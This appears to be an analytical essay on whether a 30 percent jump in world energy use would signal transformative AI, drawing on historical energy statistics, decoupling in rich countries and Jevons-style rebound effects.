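- **Measure.** World energy use is the published supply of coal, oil, gas and biomass fuels, plus electricity from all other sources divided by 0.4.
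- **Comparison.** The total for a year must exceed 1.3 times the highest total for any earlier year in the same edition. Published growth rates do not count.
- **Revisions.** The first edition that covers the year settles the question, unless the ratio is between 1.29 and 1.31. In that case the next edition settles it.
- **Omissions.** If an arbitrator finds good public evidence that the tables leave out more than 1 percent of world energy use, including power used in orbit or at military sites, the arbitrator adds the missing energy to all the years affected.
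- **Deadline.** Every year up to and including 2042 counts, and the parties wait for the 2042 figures.

The measure clause makes solar and coal power count for similar amounts. Its inputs are fuel supplies and electricity in TWh, so a publisher's later choice of η cannot affect it. However, the parties would have to calculate the total themselves, and it would not match the figure in the news. The omissions clause brings back some of the judgement that a public statistic should remove, so it applies only when the missing amount is large. The deadline clause settles whether a jump in 2042 would count, which the bet between Barnett and Sanders leaves open.

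## World energy growth from 1800 to today

World energy use has grown at least thirtyfold since 1800, but growth has not come close to the 30 percent threshold in any year on record.

Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) has the longest series, which uses the energy scholar Vaclav Smil's estimates for the years before 1965. The table compares the series' growth rates with those of a separate reconstruction, Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*. The first column uses totals from before the 2026 change of method, but the change hardly affects average growth.

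| Period | Our World in Data, growth per year | Encyclopédie de l'énergie, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1890 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1890–1940 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1940–1960 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 1960–1978 | 4.1% | 3.7% (to 1980) |
| 1978–2018 | 1.8% | 1.5% (1980–2000) |

The estimates disagree most about the nineteenth century, because they start from different totals. Smil's total for 1800 is 5,653 TWh, while the other series has about 3,500 TWh. By 1890 the two are within 5 percent of each other. Nearly all the energy people used in 1800 came from wood and other biomass, which nobody measured, so the gap is mostly due to different estimates of how much wood they burned. *World Energy Consumption* (Malanima, 2022) gives a third estimate, which starts in 1820 and includes food and animal fodder. Its growth rate up to 1890 is 1.2 percent a year, close to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie figure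 for the same years. Smil's 0.7 percent may therefore be too low, but none of the estimates puts average growth before 1890 above 1.3 percent a year.

World energy use grew fastest between 1960 and 1978, when it doubled. At that pace, the thousandfold rise some forecasters have discussed would take 180 years.

Smil's early estimates are too widely spaced in time to show whether energy use ever grew by 30 percent in a single year, but the totals for each decade nearly rule it out. In the Encyclopédie de l'énergie table, energy use grew by less than 30 percent in every decade from 1800 to 1950, with the fastest growth, 28 percent, in 1900–1910. A one-year jump of 30 percent would have been possible in those decades only if consumption had fallen in other years of the same decade. Energy use grew by 54 percent in the 1950s and 56 percent in the 1960s, but if one year had supplied 30 percent,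 growth in the other nine would have averaged only about 2 percent, which is unlikely during the strongest boom on record.

### Record years and slumps

In the Energy Institute's annual data, which begin in 1965, world energy use probably grew fastest in 1969, by between 6 and 7 percent, though it may have grown faster in some year in the 1950s. Oil drove this growth. World oil consumption rose by 7.8 percent a year before 1973, according to the Energy Institute, and oil then supplied 46 percent of the world's energy.

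In October 1973 OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, began to set its own prices, and an embargo on the United States, Japan and other importers followed. Growth in oil use slowed to 2.2 percent a year. The Iranian revolution of 1979 caused another shock, after which oil use fell and took ten years to return to its 1979 level. Total energy use also fell in the early 1980s, according to Our World in Data's *Energy Production and Consumption* (2020). It has fallen only twice since, in 2009 and 2020.

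The oil shocks slowed the long-run growth in energy use. If energy use had kept growing at its 1960–1978 rate, the world would have used about 425,000 TWh in 2018 instead of 172,500. By coincidence, 425,000 TWh is also the Metaculus median for energy use five years after AGI.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) puts growth in world energy use at 2.4 percent a year from 1972 to 1990 and 1.4 percent from 1990 to 2004. It attributes the slowdown to the collapse of energy use in the former Soviet Union and to falling energy intensity (energy used per unit of output) in rich countries. China's boom then pushed growth up again. World energy use rose by 4.3 percent in 2004, according to BP figures reported in The Engineer's *Record energy demand* (2005). That was the fastest growth in twenty years and the largest absolute yearly rise up to that time. Growth slowed to 2.7 percent in 2005,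 according to Davies and Nerurkar (2006).

Energy use grew unusually fast after both of this century's slumps. It fell in 2009, then grew by about 5.6 percent in 2010, according to BP. World of Renewables, also quoting BP, described that rate as unseen since the aftermath of the 1973 oil shock. The pandemic cut energy use by 4.5 percent in 2020, the largest decline since 1945, according to KeyFacts Energy's *bp Statistical Review of World Energy* (2022). DieselNet's *BP Statistical Review shows a sharp rebound in energy demand in 2021* (2022) records a rise of 31 EJ (about 8,600 TWh) in 2021, the largest in history.

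The Energy Institute now estimates that world energy use rose by 27 EJ, or about 7,600 TWh, in 2021, which is about a sixth of a 30 percent rise from the 2019 peak. The test measures growth from that peak, and on that basis the 2021 gain was 1.3 percent according to BP and 0.6 percent in the institute's current tables. The institute's earlier figures showed 2 percent. In practice, a 30 percent test hardly needs to measure from the peak, because energy use would have to fall by 23 percent, five times the fall in 2020, before a recovery alone could look like 30 percent growth.

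World energy use has grown at an ordinary rate since the pandemic, by 2.0 percent in 2024 and 1.7 percent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. Electricity use rose much faster than total energy use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Solar power generation grew by 30 percent that year, but solar was still too small a share of world energy for this to have much effect on total growth.

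### National surges

Energy use in single countries has grown much faster than in the world as a whole. China's official statistics show energy use rising by about 16 percent in 2003 and 17 percent in 2004, as the country built steelworks, cement plants and coal power stations. China was already one of the two largest energy users, so this is probably the best recent example of how fast a big economy can expand its energy use when it is not recovering from a war or slump. Both growth rates are only a little more than half of 30 percent.

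Indonesia's energy use rose 24 percent in 2022, from 8.18 to 10.17 EJ. This was the largest one-year percentage rise between 2015 and 2025 among the countries that the Energy Institute lists individually, and it took Indonesia 22 percent above its previous peak in 2019. Indonesia normally grows by around 5 percent a year, so part of the jump may come from better counting of coal.

At least one case above 30 percent was neither a recovery from war nor the growth of a tiny economy. In 1958 China's government launched the Great Leap Forward, a rapid industrialisation campaign in which millions of people made steel in small furnaces. Official figures put the country's use of commercial energy, mainly coal, at 96 million tonnes of coal equivalent in 1957 and 176 million in 1958, a rise of more than 80 percent. Use kept rising until 1960, then fell by 45 percent in two years, during and after one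 of the worst famines in history. The true rise was probably smaller, because officials exaggerated output in those years, and the percentage would be much smaller if the figures included the firewood and straw that most Chinese households burned. But the boom was large enough to affect the regional total. Asia's coal use more than quadrupled between 1950 and 1960, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie.

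If the 30 percent test had applied to China alone, China would have met it in 1958. The Chinese government had forced the expansion, and much of the energy went into making steel of little use. The extra 80 million tonnes of coal equivalent (about 56 million tonnes of oil equivalent) added less than two percentage points to world energy growth.

A country's contribution to world energy growth is its share of world energy use multiplied by its growth rate. China's share is now 27 percent, so if energy use elsewhere stayed the same, China's would have to rise by 111 percent in one year to meet the world threshold. The United States, with a share of just under 16 percent, would have to nearly triple its energy use. A bet on world energy use is therefore protected against being triggered by events like the Great Leap Forward, but it could also miss a dramatic AI boom confined to one country.

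### The industrial revolution as a false negative

World energy growth would not have met the 30 percent test at any point in the industrial revolution. Malanima gives a world total for every year from 1820. Up to 1890, the fastest annual growth was 3.8 percent, in 1880, and more than half of that increase came from Western Europe. In one year, 1874, energy use fell slightly. No region's energy use grew by as much as 10 percent in any of those years, even in Western Europe, where the revolution began, or in North America, where energy use rose almost eightfold over the period.

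Actual energy use probably varied more from year to year than these figures show. For most of the world, Malanima estimated firewood, food and fodder by multiplying an amount per person by the population, assuming that good harvests in one place made up for bad ones elsewhere. This method smooths out yearly changes. However, only an enormous error could hide a 30 percent jump, and one in coal use would still be visible because countries recorded coal better.

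The total grew slowly because the new fuel started from a very small share. If coal and biomass are the only sources, total growth is

g = s·g_c + (1 − s)·g_b,

where s is coal's share of energy use, g_c is the growth of coal and g_b is the growth of biomass. In 1830 coal supplied about 4 percent of the world's energy. Its use grew by about 5 percent a year over the next decade, which added only 0.2 percentage points to total growth. Biomass grew by 0.7 percent and supplied most of the rest. Coal did not overtake biomass until the first years of the twentieth century, and by 1913 it supplied 56 percent of the world's energy, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie.

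Coal's rising share of world energy would have been a better sign of the Industrial Revolution than total energy consumption, but still a late one. Coal supplied 12 percent of the total in 1850 and 25 percent in 1875, a century after James Watt's steam engine went into commercial use. A test for 30 percent annual growth in coal use would probably not have detected the transformation either, since coal use grew by about 6 percent a year even in its fastest decade, the 1850s.

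Malanima, summarizing this work, writes that total energy use grew by a factor of 3.5 to 4 from 1820 to 1913, and energy use per person by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Even a fourfold rise over those 93 years averages 1.5 percent a year, slower than the growth in 2025.

The energy clause would not have detected the industrial revolution, which Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI uses as its yardstick. Barnett could fairly answer that the clause was meant to detect a boom driven by automated labour, not a change that takes a century. In the Encyclopédie de l'énergie series, annual growth in energy use rose from 0.9 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 1.6 percent in the second, an increase of roughly four-fifths. If AI had the same proportional effect on today's growth, energy use would rise by about 3 percent a year, more slowly than it did in the 1960s. Total energy use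 would therefore not be enough to distinguish such a transformation from an ordinary economic boom.

### Lower thresholds

Lowering the threshold would make the test more sensitive but also produce more false alarms, and the historical series gives a rough idea of how many. All the one-year tests here measure growth relative to the previous peak.

| Test | When it would have fired since 1950 | Between 1820 and 1890 |
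|---|---|---|
| 5% in one year | At least once in the 1950s, then in about half a dozen years from 1966 to 1976 | Never |
| 10% in one year | Never since 1965, and probably not before | Never |
| 15% in one year | Never | Never |
| 30% in one year | Never | Never |
| 30% over ten years | The 1950s, 1960s and 1970s | Never |

World energy use would have met the 5 percent test repeatedly during the post-war boom. Annual figures for the 1950s are harder to find, but the Encyclopédie de l'énergie table implies that non-biomass energy use grew by an average of 5.4 percent a year in that decade and 5.3 percent a year in the 1960s, so growth must have exceeded 5 percent in at least one year of each decade. Energy use has not met the test since 1976 when each year is compared with the previous peak. A simpler test that compared each year with the one before would have been met in 2010 and 2021, both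 times because energy use was recovering. Measuring against the peak matters far more for a 5 percent threshold than for a 30 percent one.

When the test fired in the 1960s, it gave false positives for forecasting transformative AI, because AI had no part in the boom and the boom was not a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. For other purposes the firings may not be wrong, since cars, cheap oil and electricity did transform daily life in many countries.

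Averaging growth over ten years does not improve the test. It smooths out slumps and recoveries, which the peak-relative rule already handles, and it adds delay. It also misses the industrial revolution unless the threshold is very low. A threshold of 1.5 percent a year would first have been met in the 1870s, but it would have been met in ten of the thirteen decades from 1870 to 2000, which is too often to single out any period.

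A 10 percent test looks like a better compromise. It has no known false alarms, and there is good reason to expect few. If China and India both matched China's fastest year of the 2000s at the same time, growing by 17 percent each, while the rest of the world grew by 2 percent, world energy use would rise by about 7 percent. Other poor countries also have much catching up to do. In 2016 the average person worldwide used 57,000 kilocalories a day, against 200,000 in the United States and Canada, according to Malanima. But to push world growth to 10 percent, they would all have to catch up at once, and faster than any large country has managed outside the Great Leap Forward.

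The lower tests would detect a boom only slightly sooner. In the earlier example of a boom that starts in 2027, the 10 percent test would be met one year before the 30 percent test, and the 5 percent test two years before. Growth in 2029 is exactly 15 percent in that example, so a small revision to the data could change whether the 15 percent test is met. The lower tests have a larger advantage if the boom levels off. Growth that climbed to 15 percent a year and stayed there would double energy use about every five years without ever meeting the 30 percent test.

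Growth of 10 percent in one year would add about 60 EJ, or 16,700 TWh, to world energy consumption. If all of it came from solar panels under the current counting rules, the world would have to add about half of its present electricity output that year.

None of the sixty yearly growth rates in the Energy Institute's data reached the 30 percent threshold. On its own, that count is weak evidence, because the usual statistical bound (at 95 percent confidence) only puts the chance of a false alarm below about 5 percent a year. A 5 percent yearly chance would add up to more than half over the seventeen years from 2026 to 2042, the period left in Barnett's bets. A false alarm is unlikely because the threshold is far above any world growth rate in the data. Over the ten years to 2025, which include the pandemic, growth averaged 1.4 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so 30 percent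 is about twelve standard deviations away. That number should not be turned into a probability, because economic shocks are more extreme than a bell curve predicts. But growth in the fastest year since 1965 was less than a quarter of the way to the threshold, and no ordinary boom, rebound or national surge in the record suggests how world growth could reach 30 percent.

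## Economic growth without more energy: rich countries since the 1970s

Since the oil shocks of the 1970s, several rich countries have grown much richer while using little more energy, or even less. Economists call this decoupling. It is relative when energy use grows more slowly than output, and absolute when energy use stays flat or falls while output grows. AI-driven growth that followed the same pattern could transform the economy without meeting the energy test.

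### The United States, Britain and Germany

Before 1973, American energy use and GDP rose so closely together that observers spoke of an "ironclad link", according to Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*. The first oil shock broke this link. The American energy figures in the table come from the *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) of the EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. The GDP figures and all the British figures are approximate.

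| | 1975 | 2000 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US energy use (EJ) | 73.6 | 102.0 | 101.8 (2025) |
| US real GDP (1975 = 100) | 100 | 233 | 393 |
| US energy per unit of GDP (1975 = 100) | 100 | 60 | 35 |
| British energy use (EJ) | 8.4 | 9.8 | 7.1 (2024) |
| British real GDP (1975 = 100) | 100 | 190 | 270 |
| British energy per unit of GDP (1975 = 100) | 100 | 62 | 31 |

American energy use rose by 39 percent between 1975 and 2000 and reached its record in 2007, according to a summary of an EIA history by the law firm Mitchell Williams (2026). Output grew by about 3.4 percent a year before 2000 and about 2.1 percent a year afterwards, while energy intensity fell by about 2.1 percent a year in both periods. Energy use therefore stopped growing because output growth slowed to the rate at which energy intensity was falling.

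Britain used less energy in 2024 than in 1975. Germany's energy use fell by a little over a quarter between 2000 and 2024, while its GDP rose by about the same proportion.

These cases all follow from an identity. Energy use equals output multiplied by energy intensity, so

1 + g_E = (1 + g_Y)(1 + g_I),

where g_E is the growth of energy use, g_Y is the growth of output and g_I is the change in intensity, which is usually negative. For the United States since 2000, the right-hand side is about 1.021 × 0.979, which is almost exactly 1.

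Decoupling in the United States weakened in 2025, when energy use grew by 2 percent, about as fast as output. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* attributes the increase partly to a harsh winter and partly to economic growth and data centres. Electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 2.1 percent in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025. Koomey warns against reading a trend into two years. In the first half of 2026, total American energy use was 0.7 percent lower than a year earlier.

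### Why intensity falls

A McKinsey study of 146 countries found that economies become more efficient, more electrified and more service-oriented as they develop, according to the business news site Quartz. Technical efficiency is the easiest of these changes to observe. New cars have become about 30 percent more efficient since 2005, and new air conditioners about 45 percent, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). Electrification also lowers energy intensity, partly because of how statisticians count solar and wind power.

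A shift from industry to services can have the same effect even if no machine becomes more efficient. Suppose industry produces 30 percent of a country's output and uses 3 kWh per dollar, while services produce the other 70 percent and use 0.5 kWh per dollar. The average is 1.25 kWh per dollar. If industry's share falls to 20 percent, the average drops to 1 kWh, the same as if the shares had stayed constant and every machine in the country had used 20 percent less energy for the same work.

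The country's own statistics also cannot show whether its people now buy less steel or import it. If they import it, foreign steelworks burn the fuel instead, and the world saves no energy.

Energy intensity has fallen slowly even when energy suddenly became expensive. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, but American energy use per dollar of GDP fell by only 1.8 percent in 1974 and 2.5 percent in 1975, according to the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2008). People could drive less and turn down the heating, but most still had the same cars, houses and factories.

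### Counting imported energy

*Globally, no decoupling is expected between GDP and energy consumption*, a University of Montpellier article, calls decoupling in wealthy countries "more apparent than real". It attributes this decoupling mainly to partial deindustrialisation, as many energy-intensive industries have moved abroad since the 2000s, particularly to China.

Researchers can correct for trade by adding the energy used abroad to make a country's imports and subtracting the energy used to make its exports. Ritchie (2021), in *A number of countries have decoupled economic growth from energy use*, reports that this consumption-based measure has also levelled off or fallen in many countries, most clearly in Sweden. Some decoupling therefore remains after this correction, though Ritchie does not estimate what fraction.

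By a rough calculation, offshoring probably explains only a minor part of why American energy use has not kept pace with output since 2000. If it had kept pace, it would have reached about 172 EJ in 2025, 70 EJ more than the actual figure. For offshoring to explain the whole gap, foreign producers would have to use an extra 70 EJ a year to supply American customers, more than two-fifths of all the energy China uses. Goods sold to the United States make up only about 3 percent of China's output. Even if they took three times as much energy per dollar as everything else China produces, they would account for about 14 EJ, a fifth of the gap. Imports from other countries would add to this, and American exports would reduce it. Offshoring could matter much more for a small country that has closed most of its heavy industry.

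World energy consumption avoids this problem. One country's imports are another's exports, so trade cancels out in the world total, and a fall in the world's energy intensity can't be an artifact of trade.

### A 30 percent boom at the world's usual rate

The world uses about 30 percent less energy per unit of output than in 2000, according to the IEA, an average decline of 1.4 percent a year. The decline averaged 1.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2010, according to ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter of an international progress report. It then sped up to about 2 percent a year until 2019 and slowed to about 1.3 percent a year from 2019 to 2024.

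China caused much of the recent slowdown. Its energy intensity had been falling by nearly 4 percent a year, but the decline slowed to 0.6 percent a year after 2019, partly because China's growth shifted towards industry and exports. In 2025 the decline sped up again to more than 3 percent.

World output grew by 3.1 percent in 2025 and energy use by 1.3 percent, so energy intensity fell by about 1.7 percent (1.013 / 1.031 − 1). In *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025), the IEA judged progress too slow to meet the international goal of reducing intensity by about 4 percent a year by 2030.

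Suppose output grows by 30 percent in one year while energy intensity falls by 2 percent. Energy use then grows by 1.30 × 0.98 − 1, or 27.4 percent. If output growth were slightly above 30 percent, the year would meet the output test in Barnett's definition but not the energy test.

| Change in energy intensity | Energy growth if output grows 30% | Output growth needed for 30% energy growth |
|---|---|---|
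| +6% | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| −2% | 27.4% | 32.7% |
| −4% | 24.8% | 35.4% |
| −10% | 17.0% | 44.4% |
| −23% | 0% | 69% |

If energy intensity kept falling at its usual rate, the energy test would miss only booms in which output growth peaks between 30 and 32.7 percent. Energy use would soon meet the test if growth kept speeding up. To hold energy use flat while output grew 30 percent, intensity would have to fall by 23 percent in a single year, more than nine times the American fall in 1975.

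This calculation assumes that energy savings stay at about 2 percent a year however fast the economy grows. But new equipment is usually more efficient than old, and much more of the equipment would be new in a boom, so savings might grow along with output. In 2025, energy use rose by 0.42 percent for each 1 percent rise in output. If that ratio held in a boom, 30 percent output growth would raise energy use by only about 13 percent, and output would have to grow by about 70 percent in a year to meet the energy test. At the 2024 ratio of about 0.6, it would have to grow by about 50 percent. Nobody has observed a world boom anywhere near this size, so the historical record is not enough to tell which assumption is better.

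### Davidson and the critics of decoupling

Tom Davidson wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could cause explosive growth. Davidson had not studied in depth whether AI might break the link between output and energy, but expected explosive growth to bring large rises in both energy use and energy efficiency. Energy use could grow if people covered large areas of desert with solar panels. Efficiency could improve if AI replaced human workers, technology advanced quickly, or people came to value new products that need very little energy, such as excellent virtual realities.

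New products could change energy intensity very quickly, because they alter what the economy produces and don't depend on better machines. The world now uses about 1.6 kWh of primary energy per dollar of output. An advanced AI chip draws about one kilowatt, including cooling, and rents for around two dollars an hour, so a dollar of computing takes roughly 0.5 kWh of electricity. With solar power, computing needs about a third as much primary energy per dollar as the average product. If AI services at this intensity added 30 percent to world output in one year, energy use would rise by about 10 percent and overall intensity would fall by 15 percent. If the electricity came from coal, a dollar of computing would take about 1.5 kWh of primary energy, and energy use would rise nearly as fast as output. These figures exclude the energy needed to build the chips and data centres.

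Replacing workers with AI would save only part of the energy they use. A closed office needs no heating and nobody commutes to it, but the people who worked there still heat their homes and eat. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) puts food energy at 2.9 kWh per person per day, which comes to about 8,700 TWh a year worldwide, equal to about 5 percent of primary energy. Energy agencies' totals do not include food, but they do include the electricity an AI system uses. Measured energy intensity can still fall if the AI system produces far more than the worker did.

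Critics answer that world output has never grown for long without more energy. The University of Montpellier article finds a nearly linear relationship between world GDP and energy use from 1970 to 2015, with a gradual gain in efficiency, and predicts that growth will keep raising energy use. Contucci and colleagues find a similar pattern across countries between 1965 and 2018, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between total GDP and total energy use. That correlation is weaker evidence because a large country tends to have more of both than a small one. The world relationship is better evidence, but it covers decades in which output always grew by less than 10 percent a year and most growth came from people acquiring more houses, cars and factories.

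China's boom in the early 2000s supports the critics more strongly. In 2003 and 2004 its GDP grew by about 10 percent a year, but its energy use grew much faster, so energy intensity rose by about 6 percent a year. Building heavy industry takes a lot of energy before the new plants produce anything. An AI boom that began with the construction of robots, chip factories and power plants could follow the same course. By the table's figures, such a boom would meet the energy test when output growth reached about 23 percent, before it met the output test.

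Davidson and the critics therefore disagree more about what people would buy in a boom than about energy. Energy use could lag far behind output if people mostly bought software, virtual experiences and advice, but it probably would not if they mostly bought buildings, vehicles and machines.

### Physical limits

Physics limits how far the energy used for a given task can fall. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium by the standard process takes at least about 6 kWh, and smelters now use about 14 kWh, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of at most about 2.3. If energy use per kilogram fell by 2 percent a year, smelters would reach this limit in about 40 years. If it fell by 23 percent a year, the rate needed to hold total energy use flat while output grows 30 percent a year, they would reach it in about three years.

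Even if engineers could remove all heat losses from the energy system, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would use up the resulting threefold gain in just over four years.

After that, further savings would have to come from using energy better, with well-insulated houses and lighter vehicles for example, or from a growing share of products that need little energy. There is no obvious physical limit on how much people can value a song or a piece of software. But a given amount of energy can provide only so many houses, meals and journeys, so the physical part of the economy would have to grow much more slowly than the rest.

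Flat energy use would also be hard to sustain because energy would become very cheap relative to incomes. Suppose the world spends 8 percent of its income on energy. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth with constant energy use and prices, the share would be 0.6 percent. Few people would then have a reason to save energy, and many would find new uses for it.

### Output per unit of energy in the first industrial revolution

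Contucci and colleagues think that AI could make the economy less energy-efficient for a time. Using historical data for England and Wales between 1560 and 1900, they find that GDP per unit of energy used (the inverse of energy intensity) was about $0.21 per kWh before industrialisation, fell to $0.11 in the early phase and recovered only to about $0.13. In Italy, which industrialised later, the ratio stayed steady.

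Contucci and colleagues explain the fall in energy productivity by arguing that steam technology was "pre-scientific". Factory owners adopted steam engines because they were profitable, decades before anyone understood how to make them efficient. Electricity and microelectronics were based on established physical theories, and energy productivity did not collapse when they spread. The paper puts AI in the same category as steam because companies are deploying it widely without a settled theory of how it works or how efficient it could be.

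The historical pattern is clearer than this explanation. The data come from the economic historian Paolo Malanima, whose *Energy Consumption in England and Italy. Two Pathways towards Energy Transition* finds that energy became fully important as a source of mechanical work in England only from 1830. Before then, people burned most of their coal for heat, in homes and in industries such as brickmaking and brewing, so much of the fall in energy productivity may reflect cheap coal for warmth rather than wasteful engines. The fall was also not universal. Malanima finds that worldwide between 1820 and 1913, 1 percent more energy went with 1 percent more output, so the ratio hardly changed. The claim that science prevents such a fall rests on a handful of industrial revolutions, and China's energy productivity fell in 2003 and 2004 even though engineers understood the technology well.

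If AI did follow the English pattern, its effect on the energy test would depend on how fast the change happened. A near doubling of energy use per dollar, like England's, would add only about 1.3 percentage points a year to energy growth if spread over 50 years. If AI caused the same change worldwide in 25 years while output kept growing by 3.1 percent a year, energy use would grow by nearly 6 percent a year. That would match the fastest years of the post-war boom and meet a 5 percent test, but fall far short of 30 percent. If the change took only ten years, energy use per dollar would rise by 6.7 percent a year, and output growth of 22 percent a year would be enough to meet the 30 percent test.

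Contucci and colleagues also describe a second scenario, in which pressure for sustainability delays the spread of AI until it uses energy more efficiently, and energy productivity keeps rising. In advanced economies, energy productivity has risen by a roughly constant amount each year for the past four decades. Contucci and colleagues recommend that governments publish it at least quarterly, with separate figures for different industries and for AI, which would shorten the wait for annual energy statistics. However, there is no agreed direction in which energy productivity would signal transformative AI, since it would fall in a boom of factory building and rise in a boom of software. Events unrelated to AI, such as cold winters and changes in Chinese industry, have also moved it in recent years, and the IEA's *Energy crisis disrupts global demand trends in 2026, underscoring benefits of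 efficiency* (2026) points to another disturbance in this year's figures.

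## Cheaper energy services and rising demand: British coal and lighting

A more efficient machine uses less energy for each task, but it also makes the task cheaper, so people may do more of it. The rebound effect is the part of the expected energy saving that is lost to this extra use. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it in the 1860s, when some people feared that Britain would run out of cheap coal.

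### Jevons and the steam engine

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase coal use. Many of his contemporaries expected them to make the coal last longer, which he called "a confusion of ideas". If blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, ironmasters' profits rise, investors build more furnaces, and the price of iron falls. People then buy more iron, and the extra furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saves. Even if this does not happen in the iron trade itself, Jevons argued, growth in one industry stimulates others that also burn coal.

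Scottish iron was the best example of coal use rising as efficiency improved. Ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, yet their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have made more than thirty times as much iron.

Jevons thought the steam engine had followed the same course. Thomas Savery's early engine was so wasteful that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so in total it burned almost no coal. In 1769 the average engine could raise 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal. By 1859 the average engine in Cornwall's mines could raise 54 million pounds, and the best 80 million. Jevons concluded that efficiency had risen at least tenfold in under a century. The 1859 figures may be per 112 pounds of coal instead of the usual 84-pound bushel, in which case the average engine had improved only about sevenfold.

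Britain's population roughly doubled between 1800 and the 1860s, while its coal use grew more than eightfold. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because incomes, exports and railways were expanding too. Jevons made an exception for homes, which burned about a third of the coal, because he thought most of the coal that households saved would stay in the ground. John Maynard Keynes later found Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

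### Three centuries of artificial light

Economists can study rebound in more detail in lighting, because *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) estimates how much light people in Britain bought and what they paid for it. The paper measures light in lumen-hours. A 100-watt filament bulb left on for 26 days gives roughly a million lumen-hours. The last column of the table is price times quantity, divided by income.

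| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (£, 2000 prices) | Income per person (£, 2000 prices) | Light used per person (thousand lumen-hours) | Share of income spent on light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1711 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1,750 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 1,500 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | 250 | 3,200 | 255 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | 18 | 5,400 | 3,100 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 17,000 | 13,000 | 0.2% |

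Better lamps account for most of the fall in the price of lighting. Between 1300 and 2000, energy for lighting became about ten times cheaper and lamps became nearly 1,400 times more efficient, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. Gas lamps replaced tallow candles in the first half of the nineteenth century, poorer households began to use kerosene from the 1860s, and electric light became cheaper than gas in the 1920s.

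People's response to cheaper light varied greatly between periods. From 1800 to 1850, the price of light fell by two-thirds and use per person rose twelvefold, although incomes did not grow. From 1950 to 2000, the price fell by 86 percent and incomes tripled, but use rose only about fourfold.

The energy used for lighting also rose, by between 12-fold and 40-fold per person from 1800 to 2000, while light per person rose about 12,000-fold. Tallow cost about £5,000 per tonne of oil equivalent in 1800, so the average person's spending on light would have bought about 20 kWh of it a year. In 2000, producing the average person's light for the year would have taken about 810 kWh of electricity with 100-watt filament bulbs or about 240 kWh with compact fluorescent ones.

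The early figures are uncertain. Fouquet and Pearson's original estimates, in *Seven centuries of energy services*, implied that light per person rose 6,500-fold between 1800 and 2000, about half the increase in the 2012 version.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect*, defines rebound as

R = 1 − (actual saving / potential saving),

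where the potential saving is what people would save if they changed nothing else. Rebound above 100 percent is called backfire, and it means that the improvement increases energy use.

Rebound is direct when people use more of the service that has become cheaper, for example by driving further in a more efficient car. It is indirect when they spend their petrol savings on other things that take energy to make or use. If many people buy efficient cars, the price of petrol may fall, which encourages others to burn more. Cheaper transport may also make the whole economy grow. Economy-wide rebound is the total of these effects.

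Direct rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which people increase their use of a service when its price falls by 1 percent. If efficiency rises by a factor a and the price of fuel stays the same, the price of the service falls by the same factor. People then use a^ε times as much of it, and each unit takes 1/a as much energy, so energy use changes by a factor of

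a^(ε − 1).

For small improvements, this makes direct rebound equal to ε. The formula ignores the cost of the new equipment.

Suppose a household uses 1,000 kWh a year for lighting and buys lamps that are 10 percent more efficient. It could have the same light for 909 kWh, a potential saving of 91 kWh. If ε is 0.5, the household uses 4.9 percent more light, which takes 953 kWh. It saves 47 kWh, so rebound is 49 percent. If ε is 1.5, the household uses 15.4 percent more light, which takes 1,049 kWh. Its energy use rises by 49 kWh, so rebound is 154 percent.

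Fouquet and Pearson point out that people who don't think about energy services often assume a value of ε without noticing. Anyone who expects a 10 percent improvement in efficiency to cut energy use by 10 percent is assuming that ε is zero, and anyone who expects energy use to stay the same because the price of fuel hasn't changed is assuming that ε is one.

Fouquet and Pearson estimated ε for British lighting by fitting a statistical model to one fifty-year period after another and averaging the results. The elasticity was about 1.2 from the 1750s to the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and fell below 1 around 1900. Since 1910 it has been between 0.4 and 0.8. Other things being equal, better lamps therefore raised energy use for lighting until about 1900 and have lowered it since.

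Fouquet and Pearson suggest that the Victorians wanted more light because it let them work, study and socialise after dark. Once these activities had become part of everyday life, demand was closer to saturation, where people want little more of something even if it gets cheaper. The share of income spent on light rose until at least 1850 and then fell, which fits this account. The statistical estimates are less secure. Fouquet and Pearson left out some for the mid-nineteenth century that implied people bought much less light as they got richer, and they concede that the elasticities may be artefacts of their method.

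### Modern estimates

Rebound in household lighting is usually much smaller today. Fouquet and Pearson cite a review that put it at 5 to 20 percent, but also a study of poor rural households in India in the 1990s that found 50 to 200 percent.

Estimates that include indirect effects are higher. One British study described by Stern estimated how households change their spending when prices and incomes change, then worked out the emissions from producing each kind of good. It put total rebound at 41 percent for household gas, 48 percent for electricity and 78 percent for vehicle fuel. The study held other prices fixed, so it left out effects on the wider economy.

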